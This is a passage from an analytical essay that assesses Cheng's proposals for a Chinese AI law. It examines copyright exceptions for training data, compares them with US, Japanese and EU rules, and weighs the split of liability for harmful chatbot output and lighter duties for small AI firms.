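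The essay gives no figures for any of this. In *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究* (roughly, "Constraints on AI training data in China"), Lin Tao (2025) also judged Chinese training data to be scarce, low in quality and scattered. Lin also supported an intellectual property exemption, but blamed the commercial environment, regulation and the poor use of public data as well. Copyright may therefore be a smaller part of the problem than Cheng suggested. Even with a copyright exception, CNKI could still refuse access to its paid database.

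Cheng made the proposal in a footnote, as an example of what the law might provide. It would let a developer use works without permission or payment, for example to train a general chatbot on detective novels, if the use met certain conditions.

The use must be transformative (转换性使用), which broadly means it serves a different purpose from the original. People read a detective novel for the story, while the company copies it so that a model can learn how language works. That purpose is plausibly new for a general chatbot, but much less so for a product that writes detective novels.

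Training must not affect the normal use of the work. Publishers normally sell and license novels, so a chatbot that printed whole chapters on request would probably fail this condition.

It also must not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. The word "unreasonably" implies that owners must accept some harm, but Cheng didn't say how much. Lost licence fees are the hardest case. Every unpaid use costs the owner a possible fee, so the exception would hardly ever apply if that loss always counted as unreasonable harm. But if it never counted, owners would struggle to build a licensing market.

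The developer must also respect the author's right of attribution. A chatbot can't sensibly name every author whose book influenced a sentence. The developer could publish a list of the works it used, but it is unclear whether Cheng would have accepted this.

Most of these conditions already exist in Chinese law. Article 24 of the Copyright Law lists the uses that need no permission, subjects them to the same tests of normal use and unreasonable harm, and requires users to name the author. Cheng's main addition is transformative use, which an AI law could introduce without amending the Copyright Law because Article 24 allows other laws to add to the list. Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026), writing for the law firm Han Kun in *AI 纠纷解决（二）* ("Resolving AI Disputes, Part 2"), warn that under current law, developers who copy works for training without permission may well infringe the owner's right of reproduction.

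The scholars' draft has nearly the same rule as Cheng's footnote, by coincidence also in its Article 24. It refers to "data" and the data's "owner" instead of works and authors, and requires a purpose or function different from the original without using the word "transformative". The two differ mainly in attribution, because the draft requires developers to mark the data's source conspicuously, which might only mean naming a website or data set, while Cheng's version protects the author personally. The close match doesn't prove that Cheng wrote the draft's Article 24.

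### The case for rights holders

Authors have good reasons to object to either version. A commercial developer pays for its chips, electricity and engineers but would get authors' work for free, and the finished model may then compete with those authors. Cao (2025), in *Guardrails needed for AI growth*, reports that the deputy head of the China Writers Association called for faster work on copyright standards for AI.

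Chinese scholars have proposed several ways to share the benefits. Cai Yuanzhen (2024), in *机器学习著作权法定许可的适用基础与规则构建* (roughly, "Statutory licensing for machine learning"), proposes a statutory licence, under which the law would give commercial developers permission in return for payment. Copyright management organisations would collect the fees for authors. Fair use would cover only training whose public benefit clearly outweighs its commercial purpose. Li An, in *机器学习的版权规则* ("Copyright Rules for Machine Learning"), would let developers learn from common forms of expression for free unless the owner opts out, but would require a licence to imitate a particular author.

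The best argument for Cheng's side is the cost of finding and paying every data owner. Li Mingxuan (2025), in *论大模型训练数据的合理使用* ("On Fair Use of Training Data for Large Language Models"), argues that developers can't get permission through the market because online data has too many owners and its use is too hard to trace. The same argument is before a New York court in a group of copyright cases against OpenAI. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a US group that supports copyright owners, argues that robust markets for training licences already exist. Law professor Matthew Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, replies that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible.

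Both may be right about different material. A developer can negotiate with a publisher or a database company, but not with the owners of millions of scattered web pages. Cheng particularly wanted large, high-quality collections such as CNKI, for which payment is most practical.

### Foreign rules on training data

Cheng argued that the United States, Japan and the European Union had already opened up training data. All three comparisons leave out important limits.

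Cheng wrote that US court decisions tended to treat training as fair use, but no US court had decided the question by May 2024. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* reports that the first court to decide it ruled against the developer in February 2025. In that case, Thomson Reuters had sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up that used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* explains that in 2023 the same judge had left fair use to a jury. Cheng may have been thinking of older US rulings on search engines or book scanning, but the essay cites no case.

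Later rulings support Cheng only in part. *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (Sookman, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Judge William Alsup found Anthropic's training on books "exceedingly transformative" and fair, but held that the company had no right to fill a central library with pirated copies. Anthropic then settled with authors for $1.5 billion, according to LexisNexis. The finding on pirated copies directly affects Cheng's proposal, because neither the footnote nor the draft's Article 24 requires developers to start from a lawful copy. According to law professor Jorge Contreras (2026), another judge, in a case against Meta, thought that training would usually not be fair use but ruled for the company because the authors had argued their case poorly.

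Ross lost its appeal in September 2026, in the first US appeals ruling on AI training (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains that the court considered the finished product's purpose. Westlaw and Ross both helped lawyers find relevant law, so training a model as an intermediate step did not give the copying a new purpose. Cheng's first condition could lead a Chinese court to the same result. Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin (2025), in *從技術本位到利益平衡* ("From Technology to a Balance of Interests"), recommend a similar approach for China that would also consider the developer's safeguards against infringing output.

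The appeals ruling doesn't settle the question for chatbots, because Ross's tool only returned passages from existing court opinions. *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a growing consensus among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but sharp disagreement on other issues. So Cheng's description was premature in 2024 and is still too simple.

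Cheng described Japan as having simply freed training data from copyright. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act is narrower. It covers uses whose purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in a work, only to the extent necessary, and not if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs has explained that training a model to reproduce the creative expression of particular works may fall outside the exception. These conditions are fairly close to those in Cheng's own footnote, so describing the law accurately would have made Japan a better precedent.

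As a European example, Cheng wrote that companies in a regulatory sandbox could train AI on personal data collected for other lawful purposes without users' consent. Article 59 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows this only for systems that serve a substantial public interest in listed fields, such as health, transport safety and the environment, so an ordinary commercial chatbot wouldn't qualify. The data must be necessary and stay in a protected environment, and the company must delete it afterwards. The essay also omits the Act's copyright and transparency duties for providers of general-purpose models, which Ma Yide and Wang Ting (2025) discuss in *人工智能训练数据版权侵权风险规制* ("Regulating Copyright Risks in AI Training Data").

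### Liability for harmful output

Cheng described the AI industry as a long chain running from data suppliers and creators, through companies that produce text, images, audio and video, to distribution platforms and consumers. When something goes wrong, lawmakers tend to hold the service provider responsible. Cheng objected that providers have too little control over the technology to carry all the liability, and that an unbalanced division of liability discourages innovation and investment.

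This point is fair for a company that rents a foundation model, because it can give the model instructions and filter its answers but can't inspect the training data. The point is much weaker when one company both trains the model and runs the service, a case Cheng didn't discuss separately.

Cheng wanted the law to divide responsibility between those who make foundation models and those who build on them, define users' responsibility, exempt open-source models and create a notice-and-removal safe harbour. The essay doesn't specify the division. Under Article 90 of the scholars' draft, those who build on or use the model are generally liable. The model's provider shares liability only if it knew or should have known about illegal activity and did nothing. This protects the makers of foundation models but can leave the service provider with most of the burden, which Cheng had complained about.

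Suppose a travel company runs a chatbot built on another firm's foundation model. A customer asks about a small hotel, and the chatbot falsely answers that the owner was convicted of theft. The customer posts the answer online, and guests cancel their bookings.

Under the draft, the owner could sue the customer for carelessly spreading the claim. The owner could also send the travel company a notice with preliminary evidence and proof of identity. The company would have to forward the notice to the customer and promptly take measures such as blocking the prompts that produce the claim. If it acted too slowly, it would share liability for the additional harm. The foundation model's provider would probably not be liable, since it had no reason to know about the hotel.

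To be compensated for the bookings already lost, the owner would need to show that the travel company had failed in its duties, for example by taking no measures against false content. This is hard for someone who can't see how the chatbot works. Under the draft, only providers of critical AI have to prove that they were not at fault, and a travel chatbot probably isn't critical AI.

The owner may therefore get nothing if the customer is anonymous and the company had reasonable filters and acted quickly. This is the most serious objection to Cheng's proposal. A safe harbour suits a video platform, which hosts other people's material and can delete it, but a chatbot composes the falsehood itself and may repeat it in different words after the company has blocked one prompt. Article 87, the draft's safe harbour, also concerns users who do wrong with AI, so it fits badly when an innocent customer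 receives a false answer.

Legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) had already argued in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that China's recent AI legislation offered the public little protection. Wang Yi thinks secure remedies help people trust the law. Insurance could provide some of the missing protection. The draft lets injured people claim from the insurer of an AI provider or user, but it only encourages companies to buy cover. Lawmakers could also attach more duties to the safe harbour. Cai, for instance, would make service providers check that the model's developer had disclosed the required information.

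Cheng's open-source exemption is also very broad. Cheng named no conditions for it, not even that the model be free of charge. The Model AI Law, as Zhou Hui describes it, is more careful and reduces or removes liability for free, open-source AI only under certain conditions. Developers' lack of control over later uses is a good reason not to blame them for misuse. But they did control the model's training, and their lack of control over later uses doesn't excuse a serious defect that they knew about before release.

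### Lighter duties for small firms

Small AI companies have less computing power, data and technical experience than large ones, and find it harder to recruit. Cheng argued that equal treatment under the law could therefore favour large companies. A filing that a legal department can complete in part of a week may occupy a start-up founder for most of a month.

The essay recommends simpler filing procedures, fewer items to register, easier entry to regulatory sandboxes and help with testing fees. The scholars' draft doesn't go this far. It would give small firms access to computing power and public data, and would let regulators consider a company's size when setting fines, but its registration and risk assessment duties are the same for everyone.

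Shorter forms and lower fees would probably do little harm. Exempting small companies from safety duties would be riskier, because a team of five can release a diagnostic tool that thousands of patients depend on. Cheng's general request for "exemptions" could cover safety duties, although the examples in the essay don't. Lawmakers could limit the relief to small companies with low-risk products, judging risk by Cheng's criteria of use, capability and number of users.

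Cheng also offers little evidence here. The essay reports that small AI companies "generally" knew little about the current rules, but doesn't specify which rules. If the finding is right, these companies may need guidance at least as much as exemptions, since a shorter filing form won't help a company that doesn't know it has to file.

The foreign precedents are again less generous than they appear in the essay. The EU's AI Act gives small firms lower assessment fees and priority access to sandboxes, but they must still meet the ordinary entry conditions. In an order since revoked, President Biden told government agencies to support small AI developers. Cheng also misdescribed the order's disclosure rule as a test of whether a model was more capable than GPT-4. The order set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.
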